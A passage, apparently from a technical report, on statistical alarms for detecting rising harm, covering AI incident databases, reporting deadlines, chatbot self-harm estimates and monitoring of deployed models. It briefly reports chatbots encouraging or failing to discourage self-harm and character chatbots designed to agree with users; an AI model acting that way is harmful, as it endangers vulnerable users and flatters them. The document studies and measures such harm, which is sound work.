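Some harms are normally so rare that a single confirmed event should trigger an alarm. If a harm normally occurs once every 2,000 weeks, a system that signals at the first event has an ARL of 2,000 weeks. That is longer than the ARL of about 1,600 weeks that is suitable when a false alarm is as bad as two weeks of undetected harm, so the system doesn't need to wait for a second event.

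If the harm normally occurs once every 50 weeks, signalling at every event gives an average run length (ARL), the average time until a false alarm, of 50 weeks. Signalling only when two events occur less than four weeks apart raises the ARL to about 700 weeks.

Errors in the records can be more frequent than the harm. If mistaken reports arrive every 20 weeks, an alarm based on unchecked reports has an ARL of at most 20 weeks, however rare the real harm is. The VSD's main test required at least two events because a signal based on one would not have been credible. When there are few events, staff can instead check each one. When the VSD monitored new vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus, staff reviewed and confirmed all eight cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, according to the Marshfield Clinic Research Institute (2024). The monitoring found no signal for the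 disorder, but low vaccine uptake made any increase hard to detect.

The Korean study shows that signals based on very few events can be right or wrong. Of its 12 signals for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, seven came after only two or three cases. One came after two cases in people aged 18 to 39 who had received a first dose of an mRNA vaccine, when about 0.03 were expected. By the end of the study there were 133 cases in this group, and the rate was still 17 times the baseline. Another signal came after two cases in people aged 40 to 64 who had received a second dose of a viral vector vaccine. The estimated rate later fell from 29 times the baseline to about twice the baseline, and the signal disappeared when Jeong and colleagues adjusted for seasonal patterns.

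A period without events is weak evidence of safety. If the service had 26,000 cases in a year and no events, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 8,700 with 95% confidence, assuming complete reporting. The service also has to know which harms to look for. For example, the VSD added two rare clotting disorders to its list in May 2021, after other monitoring had linked them to the Janssen vaccine.

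### Inquiry first, stop later

A false alarm does much less harm if it leads only to an inquiry. The service can therefore use a low threshold to start an inquiry and a higher one to stop the activity. In the invented example, suppose a needless inquiry is as bad as one day of undetected harm and a needless stop is as bad as two weeks of it. The corresponding ARLs are 115 and 1,606 weeks, which give thresholds of 4.74 for an inquiry and 7.38 for a stop.

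After the risk doubles, the cohort rule's expected evidence passes the first threshold at the third update and the second at the fourth. Staff would have about a week to look for a backlog, recount the cases and read the individual reports before the rule required them to stop the activity. If they find a dangerous fault, they can stop without waiting for the second threshold.

The time between the thresholds depends on how quickly evidence accumulates. With 50 cases a week instead of 500, that time would be about seven weeks, long enough for a small audit. For a harm with a baseline near zero, the inquiry may only need to confirm that the event happened and that the activity caused it. The service can then stop after a single case.

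## Public reports of AI harm: what arrives, and how late

To run a severity alarm on an AI system from public data, an analyst would need to know how many people used it, how many of them were seriously harmed and how long the reports took to arrive. Vaccine monitors can get most of this from medical records. For AI, the public sources are databases of news stories, a few mandatory reporting schemes and the figures companies choose to publish.

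### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects news stories and other reports that the public submits, and groups those about the same event into one incident. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. The OECD runs a similar monitor that searches the news automatically.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared AI incident reporting with reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. They found that the AI databases lack support from industry and government, and often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Coverage is much better in aviation, where a study they cite estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the federal regulator's reporting systems. An analyst can use such an estimate to convert the number of reports into a rough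 number of events.

The share of AI harms that gets reported is unknown. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) say only that incident databases capture a fraction of all harms. They add that news-based databases favour dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread harm.

The records also provide little information about severity. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 AIID incidents that they classed as involving autonomous vehicles. In the severity field, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, although the incidents included fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018. The field measures effects on national security, so it is a poor guide to injuries. Only one of the three "substantial" incidents was a self-driving crash. The other two involved a navigation app during a wildfire and claims that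 Tesla had misrepresented its software. An analyst would have to reread and regrade every incident before using the database to monitor severity.

### How late the reports are

The 75 incidents had 565 reports in total, with a mean delay of 170 days. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to the delays, in which the logarithm of the delay is normally distributed, with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. If they measured delays in days, the fitted distribution implies that half of the reports arrive within 17 days (e^2.84), but 18% take more than six months and 5% take more than three years.

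The nowcast corrects only the latest six months. The researchers chose that window because six months was the 95th percentile of the delays they observed, but under their fitted distribution only 82% of reports arrive within that time. An alarm based on the fitted distribution would therefore have to correct for many more late reports than one based on the observed percentile.

The 170-day figure probably overstates how long the public takes to learn of an incident. The researchers subtract the incident date from the report date, and they don't say they used only the first report. An incident has 7.5 reports on average, and some may be follow-up stories or coverage of a trial. If newspapers wrote about a crash 1, 2 and 507 days afterwards, the mean delay would be 170 days, even though the public learned of it the next day. The relevant delay for an alarm is the time until the first report.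 If the alarm relies on the AIID, the delay also includes the time editors take to add the incident, which this calculation leaves out.

Errors in the incident date also distort the measured delay. Abraham and colleagues give two dates for the accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, October 2023 in one place and January 2023 in another. Using the January date would add nine months to the measured delay of every report about the accident.

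Delays look much shorter for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). For incidents after 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents were in the data within four months. Before 2019, delays of several years were common. The recent figures may be too optimistic because the data ended in September 2025 and incidents reported later are missing, a problem called right truncation. The nowcast multiplied the latest month's count by up to five. With a median delay of one day, the correct factor should be about two at most, and a larger factor would exaggerate chance variation in the count.

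### Adjusting for use and publicity

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report the miles they drive, which gives a measure of exposure. From December 2020 to November 2024 the cars drove 23.4 million miles, and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate fell slightly while the number of incidents stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the number of incidents reflects growing use rather than growing risk. Their explanation is plausible, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The mileage covers only California, but some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

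With so few incidents, an alarm would be slow even without reporting delays. At 39 incidents in 48 months, a doubled risk would provide only 0.31 units of evidence a month. An alarm with an average run length (ARL) of two years would take about ten months to detect the doubling, according to the approximate CUSUM formula.

Nobody records how often people make deepfakes. As a substitute for exposure, the researchers counted the stars that users had given to eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a website for sharing software. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months, because old programs fall out of use. For publicity, they used the number of Google searches for "deepfake". Their regression was

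log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure)

A rise of one standard deviation in searches went with 1.88 times as many incidents, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The researchers then treated the difference between the actual and expected numbers of incidents as a measure of risk, and looked for sudden changes in it. The number of incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted measure had already risen in March 2022, and it stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

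This adjustment could hide a real rise in harm. The time terms allow the expected number of incidents to grow steadily, so steady growth in risk would look normal. A serious deepfake scandal also makes people search for "deepfake", so adjusting for searches may remove part of the rise that the alarm should detect.

The date of the change is also uncertain. When the researchers varied how quickly they discounted old stars, they still found a rise, but its date ranged from September 2021 to February 2022. They link the March 2022 date to the release of two popular programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023.

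### A test against mandatory crash reports

California also requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to check what the AIID had missed. They compared monthly numbers from January 2019 to February 2025. They count this period as 85 months, but it spans 74.

The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they had no linear relationship. Shifting the AIID series by two months to allow for late news stories raised the correlation to 0.199, but this was still not statistically significant. A reporting delay of up to six months therefore could not explain the mismatch.

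The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated", based on the number of incidents and the recent trend. The phases based on the AIID and those based on the collision reports matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.062.

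The AIID and the collision reports were bound to disagree in 46 of the months. The AIID had no incidents in those months, which put them in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, and the collision reports never produced that phase. The two sources agreed in 13 of the other 39 months.

A small change in the threshold can also change a month's phase. A month with a single AIID incident is about 0.44 standard deviations above average, so it counts as "endemic and unmitigated" if the threshold is 0.3 and "endemic and mitigated" if it is 0.5. Switching between these thresholds changes the phase of 26 of the 128 months in the full series. The researchers say they used 0.3, but their published totals match 0.5.

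Small numbers also weaken the correlation. Suppose that collisions average ten a month with a standard deviation of five, and that newspapers report one in 12 at random, without bias (all invented figures). The expected correlation between collisions and news reports is only about 0.43. The actual correlation of 0.123 is much lower, but some of the gap between it and 1 is due to chance.

The collision reports include minor bumps, while newspapers tend to cover the worst accidents. The test therefore shows that the AIID is a poor guide to the number of collisions, but it cannot show how well the AIID tracks serious injuries.

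The AIID failed more clearly when Cruise suspended its service in October 2023. Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, and a statistical test on the mandatory reports detected the change. In the AIID, however, average monthly incidents were higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. An alarm based on the AIID could have signalled a rise in harm just after the service had stopped.

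### Whether experts did better

Abraham and colleagues claim in the abstract of the conference version of their paper that "expert reading of the same data recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". The experts were the researchers themselves, who read the AIID reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's expansion there by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after the October 2023 accident.

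Only the last two fall within the period of the comparison. The nearest changes that the statistical method found in the collision reports were in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months from the experts' dates. In the AIID, the same method found changes in February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024. The first and last of these exactly matched changes in the collision reports, and the experts identified neither.

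The researchers say they deliberately avoided company safety reports. But they already knew the industry's history, including Cruise's widely reported withdrawal, and they do not describe a separate panel that worked without seeing the collision data. Hindsight probably also helped the statistical method, because they tuned it to match known events.

The experts also used different data from the statistical method. They left out incidents outside California and all incidents involving Teslas, because a human driver was supervising those cars. Applying the same filter to the statistical method's data might have improved its results. A fair test would give the experts and the method the same records in date order, record each alarm before revealing later reports, and count the false alarms.

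Even a successful test of this kind would not show that experts can detect a rise in severity, because Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their turning points mark changes in how widely companies used the cars, not in risk.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from exposure for chatbots. They looked at conversations in which American users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. They therefore used bad answers as a proxy for self-harm.

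They first searched the incident databases, using a language model to find matching entries in the AIID and estimate how many harms each described. For the OECD monitor, they also removed duplicates and general stories by hand.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,007 to 55,013 times |
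| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| OECD individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

Two of the 12 AIID entries for 2025 accounted for almost all of the increase in estimated harms. One was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The other assessed chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. Of the other ten entries, six were about individuals, three were about safety tests and one was about a warning from psychologists. An alarm that added up the estimated harms would have responded to the publication of two general reports. Counting only individual cases avoids this problem but leaves too few cases for an alarm.

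Mengesha and colleagues then made a separate estimate from usage figures. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to their estimate of weekly American chatbot users, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They arrived at about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

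They estimated the number of bad answers from OpenAI's test results for its own models. They assumed that 60% of answers were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave an estimate of 2.4 million bad answers in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Bad answers (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
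| Bad answers per conversation | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, total harm rose by two-thirds while the risk per conversation almost halved. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, they gave it a weight of 59%, compared with 10% for "escalating" (rising risk per conversation) and 32% for no clear classification.

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the assumed share of bad answers, so the fall in risk comes almost entirely from OpenAI's test results. OpenAI ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, and its models probably gave fewer bad answers in ordinary ones. The estimate of 4 million bad answers could therefore be far too high.

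Mengesha and colleagues also assume that other companies' chatbots improved as much as OpenAI's. If 35% of the 2025 conversations were instead with other chatbots that still gave bad answers 60% of the time (an invented scenario), the total would be about 5.1 million bad answers, or 43% of conversations. The risk would still have fallen, but by much less. The improvement is particularly uncertain for chatbots that play characters, because they are popular with teenagers and their makers design them to agree with users.

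The comparison is useful for judging a long-term trend but too slow for an alarm. The researchers note that it cannot detect a rise that reverses within the year, because it uses yearly totals. They also say that self-harm is too private for incident reports to capture well, and that monitoring it needs surveys and data from the companies.

### Who must report, and how fast

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps. The table shows the main reporting rules for AI systems and self-driving cars in the European Union and the United States.

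| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
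| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| California vehicle rules | Companies testing self-driving cars | Collisions | 10 days |
| US federal crash order, 2025 version | Makers and operators of cars with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Serious crashes | 5 days |

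The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the rules that define high-risk AI systems and set their requirements. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

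Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed rules, and under the amended *Article 113*, the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules defining those systems apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says the reporting duty is meant to help detect risks early. The Commission had not published the final guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its summary in the summer of 2026.

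The duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk already applies, and the Commission published a reporting template for it in November 2025. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these reports go to the EU's AI Office while reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require public disclosure of incidents either. They focus on catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so a single user's self-harm would not normally qualify.

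The deadlines limit only part of the reporting delay. The 15 days in Article 73 and SB 53 start when the company learns of an incident, so a company that discovers a harm six months after it occurs and reports it within 15 days has met the deadline.

Companies also miss reporting deadlines. In August 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding many crash reports that had arrived several months late. At the time of most of these crashes, the deadline was one or five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. It had sent many of the late reports in a single batch, which would create a false peak if crashes were counted by the date their reports arrived.

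Shorter reporting deadlines would help most where companies already know about the harm. Abraham and colleagues recommend 24 hours for the most severe incidents and up to 15 days for the mildest.

### From discovery to disclosure

A company may discover an incident months before the public hears of it. Anthropic detected a cyber-espionage campaign using its Claude model in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it in November. Discovery can also come before the harm. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company did not alert the authorities. Incident records therefore need separate dates for the event, discovery and disclosure.

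A list of well-known incidents cannot show how long disclosure usually takes, because it leaves out every incident that is still secret. Suppose that incidents happen at a steady rate for nine months, and that half become public after one month and half after eight. After nine months, the public would know about eight-ninths of the quickly disclosed incidents but only one-ninth of the slow ones. The average delay among known incidents would be 1.8 months, although the true average is 4.5.

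Waiting longer would correct this error, but the list would still be selective. Journalists choose dramatic cases, and companies may disclose an incident only when an outsider has found it or when the investigation reflects well on them. The cases also differ too much to share one delay distribution. A researcher who finds an exposed database can report it the same day, while a company may need months to trace a hidden attack. To estimate disclosure delays, an analyst would need the dates of all incidents of one kind, including those that companies reported only to a regulator.

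### Harm that no single report shows

Even with complete and punctual reports, regulators could miss a rise in harm if they judged each report separately. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* by applying eight criteria to ten incidents to decide which ones needed an international response.

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as the espionage campaign, but less well when many small harms added up. In one case, users of the Grok chatbot created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a rate of about 6,700 an hour. The researchers thought one image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, below the response threshold of 4. The case reached the threshold only when they treated all the images as one incident with a common cause.

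The grouping still required judgement. Gomez and colleagues say the case warranted a response because of its total severity, although it did not reach level 4 in any one category of harm on their detailed scale. They chose the incidents and applied the criteria themselves, so other assessors might have reached different results.

Legal definitions make this problem worse. SB 53 defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In the invented example, a doubled risk leads to 10 extra serious outcomes a week, or 520 a year. A regulator who treated each case as a separate incident would never find one that passed the threshold. EU financial rules avoid this by requiring banks to combine computer failures that have the same cause.

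Gomez and colleagues call a continuing harm with no clear beginning or end a "standing condition", and their main example is psychological harm from chatbots. They cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 500,000 people, show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That percentage seems too low for all three together, because OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning or intent alone is 0.15%. On either figure, some users are at risk every week, so a rule that signals whenever any user is at risk would signal every week.

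The researchers propose a tolerance instead. A regulator would set a normal level for each kind of harm and respond to unusual changes in its rate, severity or distribution, as banks do with fraud losses. A severity alarm works the same way, with its baseline as the normal level and its threshold as the tolerance.

For this to work, companies would first have to agree on definitions, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different kinds of psychological harm. Then, before anyone could set a tolerance, they would have to measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Gomez and colleagues warn that public databases have too few incidents to provide a baseline, and that the companies that run the chatbots own most of the data on large numbers of conversations.

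## Alarms inside a deployed AI system

A developer has much of the data that public databases lack. It can count every conversation to measure exposure and run a classifier over each one within hours. It also decides who gets a new version and when, so it can compare two versions while both are in use. But it rarely learns what happened to a user afterwards.

### Early signs instead of outcomes

A proxy outcome is an early, imperfect sign of a serious outcome, such as a classifier's flag on a conversation. Flags arrive long before reports of harm, but classifiers also flag harmless conversations, and these false flags can delay an alarm by more time than the early arrival saves.

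Suppose the 500 weekly cases in the invented example are conversations. A classifier flags 60% of those that will end in a serious outcome and 3% of the rest. It flags about 20.7 conversations a week before the risk doubles and 26.4 afterwards, a rise of only 28%. The flags provide 0.72 units of evidence a week, compared with 3.86 from complete outcome reports. The expected evidence passes the threshold of 4.64 at the seventh weekly update, four weeks later than the cohort rule, which uses only the late reports.

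If the classifier flagged 0.3% of harmless conversations, the weekly count would rise from 7.5 to 13.4. The evidence would then pass the threshold at the third update, as with the cohort rule. Either classifier would be faster than outcome reports that take months to arrive, such as suicide registrations in England.

### A limit on average harm

An AI system's users and their requests change all the time. Most of these changes do no harm, so an alarm for every change would be useless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed an alarm that signals only when harm has risen by more than a chosen tolerance.

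Each case has a loss between 0 and 1. Here the loss is 1 for a serious outcome and 0 otherwise, so the average loss, called the risk, is the severity rate. The method tracks the running risk, which is the average since release:

running risk(t) = [risk(1) + risk(2) + … + risk(t)] ÷ t

The hypothesis of "no harmful change" is that the running risk never exceeds the baseline risk plus the tolerance. To test it, the developer needs labels, which are verified outcomes for individual cases. Labels from before the release give an upper bound on the baseline risk. Labels from after the release give a lower bound on the running risk, which the developer updates as they arrive. The system signals when

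lower bound on running risk > upper bound on baseline risk + tolerance

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%.

The alarm works only if its lower bound is valid every time it is checked. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested an ordinary lower bound with a 10% error rate on simulated data. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, but when they checked it repeatedly as data arrived, more than 10% of runs soon had at least one error. They therefore use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds wide enough to hold simultaneously at all times.

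The guarantee requires bounded losses and independent cases, but the risk can change in any way over time. Labels can arrive late, as long as they don't arrive sooner for harmful cases than for harmless ones.

Making so few assumptions leads to wide bounds, which is a problem when harm is rare. With 10,000 labelled cases and a baseline of 2%, the simplest bound, Hoeffding's inequality, puts the upper limit at 3.4%. A doubled risk of 4% would barely exceed that. Bounds that account for how little the losses vary can put the limit as little as 0.3 percentage points above the baseline. In the researchers' simulations, alarms using these bounds detected more harmful changes and needed fewer cases.

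They also tested the method on image classifiers. One was trained to recognize clean handwritten digits, and the alarm was designed to detect a 10% increase in its error rate. Of three kinds of distortion, only shifting the digits within the image consistently set off the alarm, although people can easily read shifted digits. In the other test, the classifier gave a set of possible answers for each photograph, and the alarm was designed to detect a 5% drop in how often the set included the right one. Only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused such a drop.

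An average since release responds slowly to a later rise in risk. If the risk in the invented example doubled after 52 normal weeks, the running risk would take 18 weeks to exceed 2.5%, even if the developer learned of every outcome immediately. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at regular intervals and signalling when any of the tests does. If each test has a false alarm chance of δ, the average run length (ARL) is at least 1 ÷ δ. Weekly tests with a chance of just under 1% each would guarantee an ARL of at least 104 weeks. Shin and colleagues obtain the same kind of guarantee with e-detectors. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses a related method and finds that the expected detection delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

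### Alarms without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with predictions from a second model, which estimates the size of the deployed model's error on each case. These estimates can be poor as long as they separate most of the large errors from the small ones. The researchers use labelled data from before the release to choose a cut-off that selects as many large errors as possible while keeping wrong selections below 20%. After the release, the alarm tracks the share of cases whose estimated error is above the cut-off.

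The false alarm guarantee depends on one assumption, which is that cases the second model wrongly selects are no more common, on average, after the release than before. For a chatbot, this means false flags must not become more frequent, which the developer cannot check without labels.

The researchers created thousands of changes in data on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but it still selected between 40% and 90% of the large errors. The share of wrong selections after the change was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%. The alarm detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alerts were false. An alarm based on the average estimated error detected 67%, and 41% of its alerts were false.

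The results were weaker for naturally occurring changes. The researchers trained a model for each US state to predict who earned over $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The alarm detected only 48% of the harmful changes, though just 2% of its alarms were false. On average, the alarm came about 430 cases after the change began.

A label-free alarm cannot detect a change that affects only the link between the data it observes and the outcome. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested four label-free measures on 1.37 million loans. When he changed the outcomes but not the borrowers' data, all four measures stayed exactly the same because none of them uses outcomes. In a chatbot, the equivalent would be conversations that look the same as before but more often end in harm.

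*WATCH* (2025), by Prinster and colleagues, builds on a test that measures how unusual each new case is. The test calculates a conformal p-value, which is the share of cases so far, including the new one, that are at least as unusual as the new one. If there are 100 cases and only one earlier case is as unusual, the p-value is 2%. When nothing has changed, every value is equally likely, so a run of low values suggests a change. The test accumulates this evidence through repeated bets, like those of the gamblers behind the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic.

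Podkopaev and Ramdas object that the standard version of this test raises an alarm at any change, harmful or not. *WATCH* gives the cases unequal weights to allow for expected changes. If teenagers become more common among users, earlier cases involving teenagers can count for more. If the weight of each of the two unusual cases above rises from 1% to 5%, the p-value becomes 10%, which is no longer remarkable. According to Solozobov, the method adapts to mild changes in the inputs and then distinguishes extreme changes in the inputs from changes in how the inputs relate to outcomes. The method still needs outcome reports to detect a change in that relationship.

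### Correcting the classifier with audits

A small random audit can correct a harm rate estimated from a classifier's flags. Suppose the classifier flags 0.30% of conversations, and people who read a random sample find that 0.20% of it is harmful. The developer then subtracts 0.10 percentage points from the flag rate.

After a new release, the flag rate rises to 0.45%. The old correction gives 0.35%, but several true rates are possible (all figures are invented percentages of conversations):

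| | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Harmful but missed | Flag rate | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After, same number of errors | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| After, same share of harm missed | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| After, twice as many false flags | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The old correction is right only if false flags minus missed harms still equals 0.10 percentage points. It fails even if the classifier is as accurate as before and still misses a quarter of harmful conversations, because there are now more of them to miss. It also fails if the new version mentions helplines more often and the classifier mistakes this for harm. The developer has to audit conversations with the new version to tell these situations apart. A random audit of 8,000 conversations would have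 a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07 percentage points, which is usually enough to distinguish 0.20% from 0.35%.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build this correction into the running-risk alarm. In each period they calculate

estimate = η × flag rate + (audited harm rate − η × flag rate among audited cases)

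The first flag rate comes from the unaudited conversations, and η sets how much the estimate relies on the classifier. Setting η to 1 gives the correction above. In the example before the release, that estimate is no more precise than the audit alone, because the classifier makes so many errors. The best value of η is about 0.5, which reduces the number of audits needed for a given precision from 8,000 to about 5,000.

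The false alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy, because each period's audit corrects that period's errors. But the guarantee requires random audits in every period. If audits take three weeks, the alarm also runs three weeks late, and if old audits were used to avoid the wait, the guarantee would no longer hold.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step and allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. When the images given to a classifier gradually became noisier, the risk crossed the limit at step 600. The corrected alarm signalled at about step 760, an alarm using only the labelled cases signalled at about step 800, and an alarm with no labels never signalled.

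Another experiment monitored a small language model answering questions that became harder from step 200. The risk crossed the limit at step 280. The corrected alarm went off at about step 500 and the labels-only alarm at about step 530. The choice of model for labelling the remaining answers made a larger difference, with the alarm coming at step 450 for the strongest model, GPT-4.1, and at step 509 for the weakest.

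These savings are modest, and the errors were far more common than serious harm from a chatbot would be. At a harm rate of 0.20%, one audit per step would find a harmful conversation about once every 500 steps. The classifier's flags are therefore better suited to starting an inquiry, and the audit to deciding whether to stop, as in the two-threshold system described earlier.

### Labels that arrive after the next release

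In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated the effect of late labels. They trained a classifier on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental health condition. They then gradually weakened the link between treatment and workers' reports that their mental health interfered with their work. The survey answers kept the same distribution, and the monitors that worked without labels gave no reliable alarm.

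The alarm that used labels went off when precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, had fallen by more than five percentage points. The simulation had 20 steps after the starting point, each representing about 1.7 days. The last column below shows each delay plus the time of the first alert with immediate labels.

| Label delay | First alert in the simulation | When the same fall would become visible |
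|---|---|---|
| None | Step 6 | Day 10 |
| One week | Step 10 | Day 17 |
| One month | None | Day 40 |
| One year | None | Day 375 |

The simulation covered only about five weeks and ended before labels delayed by a month could have shown the fall, so the missing alerts reflect its length as well as the delay. The alarm rule has no guaranteed false alarm rate. With 500 cases per step, chance alone would produce a fall of more than five points in roughly 7% of steps. With immediate labels, the rule signalled at step 6, stopped for three steps, and then signalled continuously from step 10.

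When a developer keeps changing the model, late labels also describe an outdated version. If a new version comes out every month and labels take three months to arrive, today's labels describe a version three releases old. They can show that the old version was harmful, but they can't provide a baseline or a correction for the current one.

### Old and new versions at the same time

A staged release gives the new version to a random share of users while the rest keep the old one. News coverage, holidays and a faster complaints form then affect both groups alike. If publicity doubles reporting in both groups, the ratio of harm reports between them doesn't change. The developer also doesn't need to know the distribution of reporting delays, as long as it is the same for both versions.

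Comparing two versions of a system takes more data than running an alarm with a known baseline. Suppose half of the 500 weekly cases in the invented example use a new version with double the risk. Each report then has a two-in-three chance of coming from the new version, instead of the one-in-two chance it would have if the risks were equal. A week's cases eventually provide 0.85 units of evidence, compared with 3.86 when the risk doubles for everyone and the baseline is known. With the usual reporting delays, the expected evidence passes 4.64 at the eighth weekly update instead of the third.

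Only half the users are exposed, so 40 extra serious outcomes occur in those eight weeks, compared with 30 in three weeks under the cohort rule. A service with 5,000 cases a week would pass the threshold at the second update.

A new version may also change how soon outcomes appear. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, allow for this, and for users who join at different times. They estimate how many outcomes would have occurred by now if everyone had received a given version:

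estimated total = outcomes so far with that version ÷ share of users assigned to it

If 10% of users have the new version and six have had serious outcomes, the estimate for all users is 60.

They calculate a margin of error for each version and add the two together. When the total margin is set to 95% confidence, the margin for one version is

√[(V + 1/η²) × ln((η²V + 1) ÷ 0.025²)]

V is the estimated variance of the total, and η is now a constant that sets the sample size at which the margin is tightest. Suppose half the users have the new version and half have the old, with 60 serious outcomes on the new and 30 on the old. The estimated totals are 120 and 60. With η² set to 1/15, the margins are about 36 and 26, so the difference of 60 has an interval from −2 to 122. Because that interval includes zero, these 90 outcomes don't quite rule out equal risk.

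The interval is guaranteed to contain the true difference at every point in time, with the chosen probability. This guarantee holds only if users are assigned to versions at random and one user's version does not affect another user's outcome. It requires no assumption about delays or seasons. But it is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as outcomes accumulate and is least reliable when a developer has seen few serious outcomes.

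In simulations with 500 users and 200 random assignments, the intervals for the difference contained the true value at all times in 99% of runs, against a target of 95%. In the simulated data, outcomes came sooner with the new version but were worth less, so it looked better at first and worse later. The same could happen with harm. The method counts only outcomes so far, so a version that causes the same number of harmful outcomes, only sooner, looks more dangerous for a while.

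Lindon and Kallus also applied the method to a real software release, in which half of the devices received the new version. They counted devices that ran out of memory and crashed, which can take minutes or hours. The method detected an increase almost immediately. Serious harm from a chatbot would be much rarer and slower to appear.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

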